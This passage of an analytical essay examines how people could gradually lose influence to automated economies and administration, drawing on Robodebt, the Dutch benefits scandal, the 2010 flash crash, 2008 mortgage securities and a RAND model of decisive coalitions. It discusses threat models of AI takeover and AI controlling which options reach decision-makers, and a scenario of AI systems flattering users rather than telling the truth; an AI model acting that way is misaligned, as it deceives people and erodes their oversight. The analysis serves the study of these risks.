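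### What the final demand would be

One of Alexander's readers doubted that an economy could exist without consumers. As arithmetic, it can. Leaving out government and trade, a country's output consists of consumption and investment:

$$Y = C + I$$

Output can be large even with zero consumption, as long as companies invest all of it. In Alexander's simplest example, a steel company buys mining robots and a robot company buys steel. Suppose a robot mines 12 tonnes of steel before it wears out, and building a robot takes 10 tonnes. A hundred robots then mine enough steel to make 120 robots, and after fifty rounds there are about 910,000. Neither company needs a human customer, because the final demand is for more robots.

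It is harder to explain why anyone would keep investing. A person who owned both companies would eventually want something other than steel and robots, and software with no goals would continue only because it had been instructed to. The loop would therefore last only if somebody had instructed the software to expand without limit and nobody with the power to change those instructions did so.

Alexander raises much the same objection. The first companies sell to people, later ones sell to those companies, and people remain what he calls the "stockholders of last resort". Nobody has a reason to pay for a loop of companies that serves no one, so he thinks one could arise only by accident. His example is a book about fly genetics that two pricing programs on Amazon pushed above $20 million. One program set its price at about 1.27 times the other's, while the other kept its price just below the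 first's. But nobody bought the book at that price, and a person could reset it. A loop of companies would use up physical materials such as steel, so its owners would see that they were losing money.

Small errors might be harder to notice. Alexander suggests that a mining company could be a hundred layers removed from any human customer, with each layer slightly misreading what the next one wants. If each layer preserved 99% of the original purpose, 37% would survive all hundred, but at 95% per layer, less than 1% would. These figures hold only if nothing corrects the errors. Customers do correct them when they stop paying for useless goods, as long as those customers supply most of the companies' income.

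Competition would not quickly eliminate companies that serve their owners either. Suppose one company earns 30% a year on its capital and reinvests everything, while an otherwise identical one pays 1% of its capital to its owners each year and grows by 29%. After about 90 years, the second company would be half the size of the first. The gap keeps widening, but owners would have a long time to object, and the owners of the company that reinvests everything can start withdrawing money too.

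### Whether influence can pass to nobody

Companies can nevertheless produce an outcome that harms all their owners. Suppose ten groups of people each own one company. If a company expands, its owners gain 10, but every group, including them, loses 2 from the pollution. Expanding therefore leaves a company's owners 8 better off whatever the others do. But if all ten companies expand, each group gains 10 and loses 20, even though the software did exactly what each group asked.

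This is ordinary pollution on a larger scale, and the ten groups could still stop it together. They would have less control if customers bought from the other nine companies whenever one held back, because no group could then change the amount of pollution by itself. Everyone can lose influence at once without anyone gaining it, as drivers do in a traffic jam.

It is therefore coherent to suppose that nobody gains the influence people lose. This is a third possible outcome beside AI rule and oligarchy, and it does not require AI to have goals. Davidson himself described a version in which AI companies might stop selling truthful systems because customers and governments preferred flattery, until even the companies' executives had nobody to warn them. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely, because customers would need accurate answers on anything they could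 check and employees would want the truth.

An automated economy that nobody controls is less stable than the other two outcomes. Control of it would be enormously valuable to any general, government or group of shareholders who could take it, and the software would have no goals that would lead it to resist. If one of them succeeded, the result would be oligarchy. Nobody would succeed if rivals kept blocking one another, if stopping the machines would cause famine, or if no one understood the system well enough to redirect it.

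## Whether automated administration is more than familiar bureaucracy

People described institutions that nobody seemed to control long before anyone could automate them. The German sociologist Max Weber gave the standard account in *Economy and Society*, published in 1922, after his death. In a bureaucracy, trained officials apply written rules, keep files and answer to superiors. They decide cases "without regard for persons", so people with the same claim get the same answer whatever their rank. Weber thought this made bureaucracy faster and more predictable than rule by a king's favourites. He also wrote that it works better the more it is "dehumanised", meaning that officials keep love, hatred and other personal feelings out of their work.

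The phrase "iron cage" comes from Talcott Parsons's 1930 translation of another book by Weber, *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*. Weber was describing the modern economy, which determines how everyone born into it lives, but later readers applied the phrase to bureaucracy. The phrase fits bureaucracy because Weber considered an established one among the hardest social structures to destroy. He also observed that a bureaucracy will work for almost anyone who takes control of it, so a conquering army only has to replace the top officials.

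In *On Violence* (1970), the political theorist Hannah Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody" and thought it could be the most tyrannical kind of government, because it leaves nobody to argue with or hold responsible.

A critic can describe AI administration using only familiar ideas about bureaucracy. Software applies rules without regard for persons, and no individual answers for the result. Weber's ideal clerk already set aside his own goals at work, so replacing him with software that has no goals seems only to complete what Weber described.

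### What officials do with the rules

Real officials differ from Weber's ideal. Michael Lipsky, an American political scientist, studied teachers, police officers and welfare workers in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). These workers had too little time for their cases, and their rules were often vague or contradictory, so they had to decide whom to help first, whom to believe and which rules to overlook. Lipsky concluded that these choices effectively become the policy, whatever the legislature intended.

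Discretion can also harm people. Lipsky found officials who favoured the clients most likely to succeed, relied on stereotypes or kept people waiting until they gave up. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to like AI partly because it would not take bribes, and citizens might like it for the same reason.

But officials can also delay an order, leak it or refuse to carry it out, and stricter rules do not remove this power. Suppose a ministry tells a caseworker to reject every late form, including one from a man whose letter explains that he missed the deadline because of his wife's funeral. She is no longer allowed to excuse him, but she has read his letter and can see the rule's effect. She can still break the rule, complain to her manager or call a journalist. If software rejects the form, the ministry no longer has an official who makes the decision or sees its effect.

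The number of witnesses matters. If $m$ officials see a bad policy at work, and each independently has a probability $p$ of trying to expose it, the chance that at least one of them tries is

$$1-(1-p)^m$$

If each of a thousand caseworkers has a 1% chance of speaking up, at least one almost certainly will. If ten engineers and managers run the system instead, each with the same 1% chance, the chance that any of them speaks up is just under 10%. These figures are only illustrative, because real officials influence one another. Speaking up also achieves nothing unless somebody acts on it.

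This shift began well before modern AI. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described it in 2002, using Dutch student grants and traffic fines as examples. Computers already made most individual decisions, and discretion had moved from the officials who dealt with the public to the people who designed the systems.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, used little arithmetic beyond division. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of a Royal Commission's findings on the scheme. The welfare department compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the totals their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed and the person did not explain why, the software spread the employer's total evenly over the period the employer had given.

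Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the other half. If her employer reported A$26,000 for the year, the software divided this evenly across all 26 fortnights, or A$1,000 each. It therefore counted income in the 13 fortnights when she had truthfully reported none, and billed her for benefits she had been entitled to.

The department had compared these records for years, but compliance officers used to check the most suspicious cases, about 20,000 a year, by contacting the person and, if necessary, the employer. Robodebt was supposed to handle about 867,000 discrepancies with as little staff time as possible. People had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. To force them to respond online, the department left the compliance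 staff's telephone number off its letters. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commission's conclusion that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Federal Court judge Beach (2026) reports that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The judge also notes many documented deaths connected to the debts.

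People inside the government objected from the start. In 2014, departmental lawyers warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. In January 2017, the head of the department told staff that its method of calculating debts had not changed. The Canberra Times reports that Colleen Taylor, a front-line worker, replied that her boss was being misled. Macdonald (2023) reports in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that other staff felt silenced when they raised concerns, and that some left the public service.

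Outside criticism did not stop the scheme quickly either. By Christmas 2016, newspapers and social media were full of reports of wrong debts, and ministers attacked the people who complained. Members of an appeals tribunal ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The department corrected those cases and carried on as before, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish the rulings.

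The government gave way only after two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. It recalculated the first debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. But the case also led it to consult the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, who said that averages alone could not establish a debt. The government then conceded the second case, which Victoria Legal Aid had brought for Deanna Amato, and stopped raising debts on averages alone.

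Finding out who was responsible took longer. The judge who approved an earlier settlement, in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), thought the scheme was more likely the result of a blunder than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission, which a new government had promised before its election, then heard 115 witnesses and published thousands of internal documents. The documents supported allegations that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared. In June 2026, Beach approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million. SBS reports in *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds* that a separate inquiry found 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times.

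Arendt observed in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* that a court turns the cogs of an administrative machine back into people who must answer for what they did. The Commission could do the same because people had designed the scheme and written emails about it. If software had drafted the proposal and the replies to critics, the Commission would have had fewer people to question, although ministers would still have had to explain why they approved the proposal.

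### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Many more officials took part in the Dutch scandal. The tax authority paid parents an advance towards childcare costs and later checked whether they were entitled to it. It interpreted the law as all or nothing, so a parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove that she had paid the last €500 of her own share might have to repay the full €10,000.

From 2013 the authority also used a self-learning model to choose which applications officials should check. Amnesty International, in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), found that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and that the officials who received high-scoring files were not told why they had scored high. The unjust recoveries lasted from the mid-2000s until 2019, and the government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

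Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, wrote in a 2017 memo that the authority had treated one group of parents reprehensibly and should compensate them. Her superiors set the memo aside, and it became public only in 2020. Parents who went to court also had little success at first, because the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing interpretation until October 2019.

The parents' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, kept pressing their case, as did two members of parliament and journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. Shorten (2021), an opposition politician in Australia, complained that no minister there had lost a job over Robodebt.

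### Who was able to stop them

Both scandals support the critic. The software had no goals, and the officials and ministers behind it wanted familiar things, such as savings and a reputation for being tough on fraud. The Dutch case also makes it hard to argue that human officials reliably protect people. Caseworkers and judges saw the parents' files for years, and most of them applied the harsh rule.

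The way the scandals ended is better evidence for the other side. Everyone who helped stop them could recognise an injustice, and the government either needed them or could not ignore them. The Australian department's scheme was designed to do without staff, but when its online system failed, the department had to hire many temporary workers to answer enquiries. The department could ignore Taylor and the tribunal but not a Federal Court judgment.

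However, the victims had little economic power. Many were on benefits, and they could not have forced a change by withholding work or taxes. They won because the law gave them a right to sue and because lawyers, reporters and voters took their side. This counts against the strongest form of the dependence argument, according to which a government can mistreat people it does not need for as long as it likes. But institutions still needed these allies, just as they need the nurse who votes to support her disabled brother.

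Replacing caseworkers with software therefore makes a familiar danger worse by degrees, because fewer people see the harm and those who remain have less contact with the victims. As with soldiers, it becomes a different kind of danger only when nobody who could refuse is left. But clerks can refuse at an earlier stage than soldiers, for example by declining to send a letter long before the government needs soldiers.

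### AI in government offices in 2025 and 2026

Governments now have much more capable software, but so far they have mostly used it alongside officials. In 2025 an engineer working for the Trump administration's cost-cutting team used a language model to pick out contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the code from a source and reported that the model had processed only the opening part of each contract and had valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands. The department said that its staff reviewed the list before cancelling anything. The leak and the staff review were both safeguards that depended on people working inside government.

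Amsterdam had a better experience, partly because officials there remembered the benefits scandal. *MIT Technology Review* and its reporting partners described in 2025 how the city built a model to select welfare applications for investigation and tried hard to make it fair. In a live trial, the model developed new biases and did no better than caseworkers, so the city dropped it. Amsterdam could make that comparison because it still had caseworkers. If it had dismissed them years earlier, it could only have compared the model with another program.

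American health insurance shows how an official can keep formal authority over a decision while software largely determines the outcome. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, scheduled a six-year trial from January 2026 in which companies use AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in six states. The companies earn a share of the money they save, but a qualified clinician must make any decision to refuse approval. How much this protects patients depends on whether the clinician has enough time and independence to disagree with the software. A doctor who must clear thirty files an hour will mostly sign what the software recommends.

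### Whether AI could make government easier to challenge

AI might also make government less like Arendt's rule by nobody. An auditor can give a program the same application twice, changing only the applicant's nationality, and see whether the answer changes. Nobody can run that test on a clerk, who remembers the first application and may not know his own prejudices. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language, make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts and give people a clear way to seek review. It also proposed a body to audit such systems. Robodebt's method was easy to explain, but its debt notices gave no explanation. The department chose to keep the method secret, and a law could forbid that.

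AI could also make appeals easier. Someone with a wrongful debt of $600 and an 80% chance of winning can expect to gain $480 by appealing. If finding old payslips and writing the appeal takes time and worry that she values at $500, she will probably pay the debt. If an AI assistant reduces that to $20, she will probably appeal. KFF, a health research organisation, found that private Medicare insurers refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023. Patients appealed only about 12% of the refusals, but over 80% of those appeals at least partly succeeded. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so those who didn't would have won less often. Still, many of them probably gave up on treatment they were entitled to.

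Cheap appeals would have helped many of Robodebt's victims, but they might not have ended the scheme. The department had already lost appeals, cancelled the individual debts and gone on sending the same letter to everyone else. It changed the method only when it faced a court it did not control. If a department also ran the software used to decide appeals, it could make them free and instant and still determine in advance which arguments would succeed.

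## Whether an economy beyond human understanding would be new

A law could have forced the Australian government to explain its Robodebt calculations, but Kulveit and colleagues fear a problem that disclosure laws would not fix. They write that an economy run by AI might become too complex for people to understand, leaving them unable to make informed economic decisions or regulate it effectively. They compare people in that position to cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence".

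A sceptic can answer that nobody has ever understood the economy. Two classic defences of free markets start from that fact and present it as a good thing.

### How people use knowledge they do not have

In *I, Pencil*, Read (1958) argues that no single person knows how to make an ordinary pencil. The cedar comes from Oregon and northern California, the graphite from Ceylon and the pumice in the eraser from Italy. The loggers need saws, rope and coffee, which other people make or grow. Even the president of the pencil company contributes only a tiny part of the know-how, and hardly anyone involved works because they want a pencil.

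The economist Friedrich Hayek had already explained how such people coordinate their work in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). An economy depends heavily on knowledge of particular times and places. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half-empty, and an estate agent knows which flat has just come free. Hayek argued that people like these could not usefully send all they know to a central planner, because statistics lump together things that differ in location and quality. Economists now call this local knowledge, although Econlib notes that Hayek never used the term.

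Prices give other people as much of this knowledge as they need. In Hayek's example, the price of tin rises because a mine closes or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal. Manufacturers everywhere then use less tin, without needing to know which happened. Perhaps only a handful of people know the cause, yet tens of thousands adjust in the right direction. Hayek approvingly quoted the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who thought civilisation advanced by increasing the number of "operations which we can perform without thinking about them".

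### Four things people might not understand

Hayek and Read show that people can prosper in an economy they do not understand. But an economy can be "beyond human understanding" in at least four senses.

1. No single person understands the whole.
2. No group of people could explain the whole by pooling what they know.
3. Some parts work in ways that nobody understands, including the people in charge of them.
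4. Nobody can tell whether the results are good, or nobody can correct them if they are bad.

Read's pencil example shows that no single person understands the whole economy. Hayek's point about statistics shows why a committee of experts would not either. Economists still disagree about why British wages lagged during the industrial revolution, even with the records and two centuries of hindsight.

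Parts of an economy that nobody understands are rarer, but they are not new. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and patients took it for decades because it relieved their headaches, but the pharmacologist John Vane worked out how it relieves pain only in 1971. AI would add many more such parts. Developers train modern AI systems on data instead of writing out their rules, so they usually cannot say exactly why a system made a particular decision. If a firm lets an AI system choose its suppliers, nobody may know why the system dropped a certain steelworks.

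The example of aspirin suggests that a lack of understanding need not matter as long as people can judge the results. It is harder to say whether they could judge and correct the results of an AI economy, but people have already had to deal with several systems they did not understand.

### The flash crash

American share prices had been falling all day on 6 May 2010, amid bad economic news from Europe. That afternoon an investment firm set a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth over $4 billion, regardless of price. These contracts are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. According to preliminary slides from the SEC (2010), the American stock-market regulator, the index was down 4.35% at 2:40 p.m. and 8.58% a few minutes later.

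A simple rule stopped the fall in the E-Mini. Duffy (2010), who chaired the company that ran the exchange, told the Senate that the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second. The exchange's computers then automatically paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price stabilised. Some shares had meanwhile traded at a penny or at $100,000, and Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash* reports that exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

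The rule stopped the crash without anyone having to understand it, because it responds to a sudden fall whatever the cause. The official explanation, the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), came almost five months later. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives some of its figures. In the 13 minutes before the pause, the firm sold about 35,000 contracts. The firm and others who were selling for more than a quick profit sold about 80,000 in total, while comparable buyers bought only 50,000. Short-term traders were left with the other 30,000 and rapidly traded contracts among themselves.

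People have argued about the causes ever since. In *Crash Cart*, a response to the official findings, Chilton (2010), a commissioner of the futures regulator, the CFTC, concluded that there was "no one culprit". Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, studied high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. A later version of the paper concluded that these traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. Mother Jones (2010) quoted a newspaper's summary of the official findings, which said that market manipulation had played no part. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to manipulating the market, but economists still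 dispute how much his orders mattered.

So no group of people understood the market as a whole, either during the crash or for years afterwards. But people could tell that something had gone wrong. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture had cost about $40 that afternoon, so anyone could recognise a price of one cent as a mistake. Trading could also be stopped with little harm, since very little depends on whether people can trade futures for five seconds.

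### The mortgage securities of 2008

Before the financial crisis, banks bought home loans and sold investors claims on the repayments. For example, a bank might pool two mortgages of $100,000, each with a 10% chance of paying nothing. It sells a senior claim to the first $100,000 repaid and a junior claim to whatever is left. The senior claim loses money only if both borrowers default. The bank can then pair two junior claims from different pools and sell a new senior claim on those.

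| Chance of losing money | If defaults are unrelated | If all borrowers default together |
|---|---|---|
| One mortgage | 10% | 10% |
| Senior claim on two mortgages | 1% | 10% |
| Junior claim on two mortgages | 19% | 10% |
| Senior claim on two junior claims | 3.6% | 10% |

Real pools contained thousands of loans, so the senior claims looked almost perfectly safe as long as defaults were mostly unrelated. When house prices fell across the United States, far more borrowers defaulted together than the calculations had allowed for.

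Somebody understood almost every part of this system. Many mortgage brokers knew that borrowers had invented their incomes, but they earned a fee for each loan and did not bear the loss if it failed. The price investors paid therefore did not reflect what the brokers knew. Investors relied on ratings from agencies that the banks paid. Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England estimated in 2009 that fully understanding one of the most complicated securities would have required reading more than a billion pages.

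For several years, most buyers of these securities could not tell whether they were any good. A few investors worked it out by studying the loans, and made fortunes betting against them. Everybody else found out when borrowers stopped paying, and American employers cut nearly nine million jobs in the recession that followed. In 2010, after this damage, Congress required lenders to check that borrowers could repay and, with exceptions, required the firms packaging loans to keep 5% of the risk. Legislators could write these rules without understanding any particular security.

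### Proofs that computers have checked

Mathematicians now have a clearer example of results that people can check but not understand. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, mostly the work of a model it had not released. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and each result took an average of about three hours of computing.

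Some of the manuscripts baffle specialists. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone straight into the bin. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts for errors within a day of their release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

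A program called Lean can check a proof that nobody has read. A person or another AI system first translates the proof into code, and Lean then tests whether each step follows logically from the ones before. About 42% of the main results came with such code, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Mathematicians can therefore have good reason to believe those results without knowing why they are true.

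However, they still have to know what Lean has checked. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports on an earlier OpenAI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. Anyone who read the paper to learn why the code was correct would have been studying the wrong argument.

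A proof can also be valid but prove the wrong statement. In October OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework underlying particle physics, exists in a precise mathematical sense. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post, objects that the proof establishes a weaker kind of existence, which the official statement of the prize problem rules out. Lean cannot settle that dispute, because the dispute depends on what mathematicians meant by the problem.

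Economies are harder to check than theorems for the same reason. A government could define some results precisely enough for a computer to verify, such as whether every household received a minimum income. But nobody has a formal definition of a good school or a fair price for land, and software could satisfy an official's definition without giving people what they wanted. Some results also take a long time to appear. A bad pencil breaks the same day, but a worker may wait forty years to find out whether someone has managed her pension well.

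### When there is nobody on the spot

A defender of the agentless version can accept Hayek's argument and still think AI would be different. Hayek wanted decisions left to the "man on the spot", who knows the local circumstances. If AI makes those decisions, there may be no such person. Prices would still change, but they might no longer reflect what people know or want.

The argument is weak with respect to knowledge. Software that tracks every steamer can detect which ones are half-empty, and Hayek's reasoning requires only that whoever decides has the facts. The mortgage brokers also show that human local knowledge does little good when the person who has it gains by keeping quiet. But people on the spot notice things nobody asked them to look for, as the caseworkers at the Australian department did, and software might miss these things or not be instructed to report them.

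People's wants raise a more serious problem. Hayek wrote that people have ends "whose relative importance only these individuals know". Software with no goals has to take these ends from instructions or infer them from behaviour. A shopping program that orders a family's food based on last year's purchases sends the market an estimate of what the family wants. The estimate may be excellent, and the family can correct it if it isn't, but only if they still pay attention to what they eat.

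Even a perfect estimate of what people want affects prices only in proportion to what they can spend. Suppose a country has 1,000 tonnes of tin a year. Households spend $9 million on tin for food cans, and the owners of data centres spend $1 million on tin for electronics. The price is $10,000 a tonne, and households get 900 tonnes. If the data-centre owners raise their spending to $91 million and households still spend $9 million, the price rises to $100,000 a tonne and households get only 90 tonnes.

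The canner responds to the new price as Hayek described, by using less tin without asking why it costs more. The price system works as well as before, but people's wants count for a tenth as much in it because people account for a smaller share of spending. They would lose just as much influence if everybody understood the tin market perfectly. Still, the ignorance that Hayek admired does make the change easier to miss, because a canner sees the same high price whether the tin is going to hospitals or to companies that trade mainly with one another.

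### Whether AI could explain the economy to us

AI might also help people understand the economy better than they do today. At two minutes a page, one person would need about 17,000 years of full-time work to read Haldane's billion pages. If an AI system could read a thousand pages for a dollar, it could read them all for $1 million, far less than investors lost. A pension fund could then use it to learn which loans looked suspicious and what would happen if house prices fell everywhere at once.

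AI may weaken Hayek's reason for thinking that nobody could pool local knowledge. A shipper keeps much of what he knows in his head, but a shipping program can keep records, and its owner can copy them. A regulator with access to the records of every such program might see more of the economy than any planner ever has. If only one company had that access, it would gain great influence over everyone else.

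AI can already produce explanations quickly. According to *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, other groups began using AI agents to write explanations of the proof within hours of the release of its Lean code. It is harder to know whether to believe them. OpenAI's unreleased model had presented one of the company's most prominent results as proved, but when Lee asked ChatGPT about that result, ChatGPT's answer described it as "a serious hallucination". Readers who could not follow the mathematics had no way to tell which model was right.

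People can test an explanation by checking its predictions, even if they don't understand the whole system. If an AI adviser attributes a shortage to a port closure, the shortage should end after the port reopens. People can also ask a second adviser. If each adviser misleads them 10% of the time and the errors are unrelated, both will mislead them only 1% of the time. But if the two advisers learned from the same data and make the same mistakes, both will mislead them 10% of the time. The same arithmetic applied to the mortgage securities, which investors in 2008 also had experts to explain. An adviser paid by the firm it reports on could fail as the rating agencies did.

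### Understanding and influence

People can keep influence over an economy they barely understand, and they can lose it even if they understand the economy as well as before. The comparison with cattle obscures this by making ignorance and powerlessness sound like the same problem. A cow that understood the farm perfectly would still be slaughtered. The farm's customers may know less about it than the cow does, yet the farmer would have to change his methods if they stopped buying.

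In mathematics, understanding is valuable for its own sake. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the subject's highest honours, signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems could undermine the purpose of mathematics. If people stopped understanding new proofs, they would lose something many of them love, but few people value understanding the supply of tin for its own sake.

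To influence what happens, people mainly need to know what each of their choices would lead to. Someone in a control room with a thousand unlabelled switches that run a city could change almost anything but could not bring about any particular result. Accurate labels would fix this, even if nobody knew how the wiring worked. Voters who must choose between two economic programmes without knowing what either would do will pick the better one half the time. If they follow an adviser who is right nine times out of ten, they will pick the better one nine times out of ten, even though they understand the economy no better.

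Most of the incomprehension that AI would bring is therefore the kind Hayek described, and people lose little influence to it as long as they can judge their options. The situation would be new if nobody could predict the effects of any of their choices or recognise a bad result afterwards. People could then keep all their votes and legal powers but have no way to use them for their own benefit. This has not happened in any of the cases so far, though the buyers of mortgage securities came close for a few years.

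When a system fails, people who don't understand how it works may also have to switch all of it off, whereas an engineer who understood the fault could replace one program. The exchange could switch everything off in 2010 because it lost only five seconds of trading. A country that relied on AI for its food could not switch the AI off for a month while investigators looked for the fault, unless it had kept another way to run its farms, ports and warehouses.

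## Whether people would notice and reverse the loss

A country that could not switch its AI off would have to notice trouble early and correct it in stages. Industrial societies have done this before. British workers eventually won shorter hours, safer mills, legal trade unions and the vote, although many of the people machines first displaced died before they could benefit. People could also regain influence without taking back every job. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines meaningful agency as the ability to shape important aims, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could keep this ability, because losing influence in the economy, the state or culture makes it harder to keep in the other two.

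### How losses could reinforce one another

Until now, people who lost power in one part of society could often get help from another. The children in British cotton mills had no power over their employers, but campaigners turned public opinion against child labour, and Parliament restricted it in 1833. This kind of help depends on people having influence somewhere, and they may have none if companies that need no workers fund the politicians and own the media that report on them.

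Suppose that automation costs people 10 points of influence on a scale of 100. With less money they lose some say over policy, and the new policies cost them more money. Each round of losses is $g$ times the size of the one before, but resistance reduces that multiple by $r$. As long as $g-r$ is below 1, the total loss is

$$\frac{10}{1-(g-r)}$$

| Reinforcement ($g$) | Resistance ($r$) | Total loss |
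|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 20 |
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 1.1 | 0.3 | 50 |
| 1.1 | 0.2 | 100 |

Nobody has measured these quantities, and mutual reinforcement can stop well short of total loss. But the last three rows of the table differ only in how strongly people resist. If losing influence also weakens that resistance, a society could move down the table without any change in the technology.

A remedy for a problem in one part of society can also make people more dependent on another part. If wages collapse, the obvious remedy is for the government to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Suppose a family that used to get a fifth of its income from the government now gets four-fifths. A 10% cut in those payments would once have cost it 2% of its income, and now costs it 8%. The family has escaped poverty, but a government it displeases can now do it more harm. Its protection depends on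 voters knowing what the government is doing, and therefore on journalism and the rest of culture, where AI may produce most of what people read.

A country that limits its use of AI can fall behind rivals that don't. Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *Anarchy as Architect* (2024) that rivalry pushes states towards whatever internal structure makes them strong with the technology of the day, whether or not it is good for their people. The nobles of Poland-Lithuania, for example, kept their king weak and his army small, and between 1772 and 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the country among themselves. If a country that reserves jobs for people grows by 2% a year and an equally large rival grows by 5%, the rival's economy will be about 1.8 times as large after 20 years.

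Some limits on industry cost little. In 1837 the economist Nassau Senior argued that cotton mills made their entire net profit in the last hour of the working day, so a shorter day would ruin them. Parliament passed the Ten Hours Act ten years later, and the industry kept growing. Reserving for people every job that AI could do would cost much more than shortening the working day by an hour or two, but a country might be able to afford to reserve the few jobs that matter most for keeping human control.

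### Why a slow loss may provoke little protest

*Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a theory of why capitalism survives its crises, includes a formal model of the decision to join a revolt. In the model, a person discounts the possible gain because it is distant and uncertain, and because one more participant hardly changes the outcome. She also weighs what she might lose by joining about 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain. Suppose joining costs her $1,000 and has one chance in 10,000 of making the difference. If we ignore the model's other adjustments, she joins only if success is worth more than $22.5 million to her. The calculation leaves out a great deal, since people also join revolts out of anger, loyalty or principle, but it helps explain why widespread discontent so often leads to nothing.

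People also judge a loss against what they are used to. Suppose their expectations move halfway towards their actual circumstances each year. If living standards suddenly fall by 20 points, people feel a gap of 20 points at first, 10 a year later and 5 the year after that. If living standards instead fall by one point a year for 20 years, the gap never reaches 2 points. People who protest only when the gap exceeds 5 points would protest for two years after the sudden fall, but never during the gradual one. Real expectations may adapt less completely, since people compare themselves with their neighbours and with what politicians promised them.

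A loss of influence is harder to notice than a loss of income, because people don't receive regular figures for their influence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over armed forces could shrink in steps too small to detect until commanders had already given up their authority. It suggests that researchers look for the trend in measurements taken over many years, once they have agreed on what to measure.

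### The RAND model

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by RAND, an American policy research organisation, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose measures based on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question by agreeing, and minimal if it would stop being decisive when any member left. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions and the size and membership of the minimal ones.

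A five-member board that decides by majority, for example, has ten minimal coalitions of three members each. The table shows how they change as AI systems take over seats.

| Seats held by AI | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Replacing one member of a five-person board with an AI system removes six of the ten three-person majorities that people could form by themselves, so a small change can matter more than it appears to. But if AI has no goals, each system votes as somebody has instructed it to, and a mayor who supplied the software for three seats would control the board. Moon and Boudreaux's model ends with a single minimal coalition that decides everything. That coalition could consist of three generals, so we would have to know its members to tell oligarchy from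 rule by AI.

Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways people can lose agency. Automation can remove them from decisions, AI systems can gain a share of decision-making power, and AI can control which options reach the people who decide. Boudreaux considers this last mechanism, agenda control, the most subtle. He explains in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that people would not know about the options the AI had excluded.

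Whoever sets the agenda can determine the result even if everyone votes freely. Suppose three equally large groups on a council disagree about what to do with the site of an old factory.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Homes | Park | Data centre |
| Group B | Park | Data centre | Homes |
| Group C | Data centre | Homes | Park |

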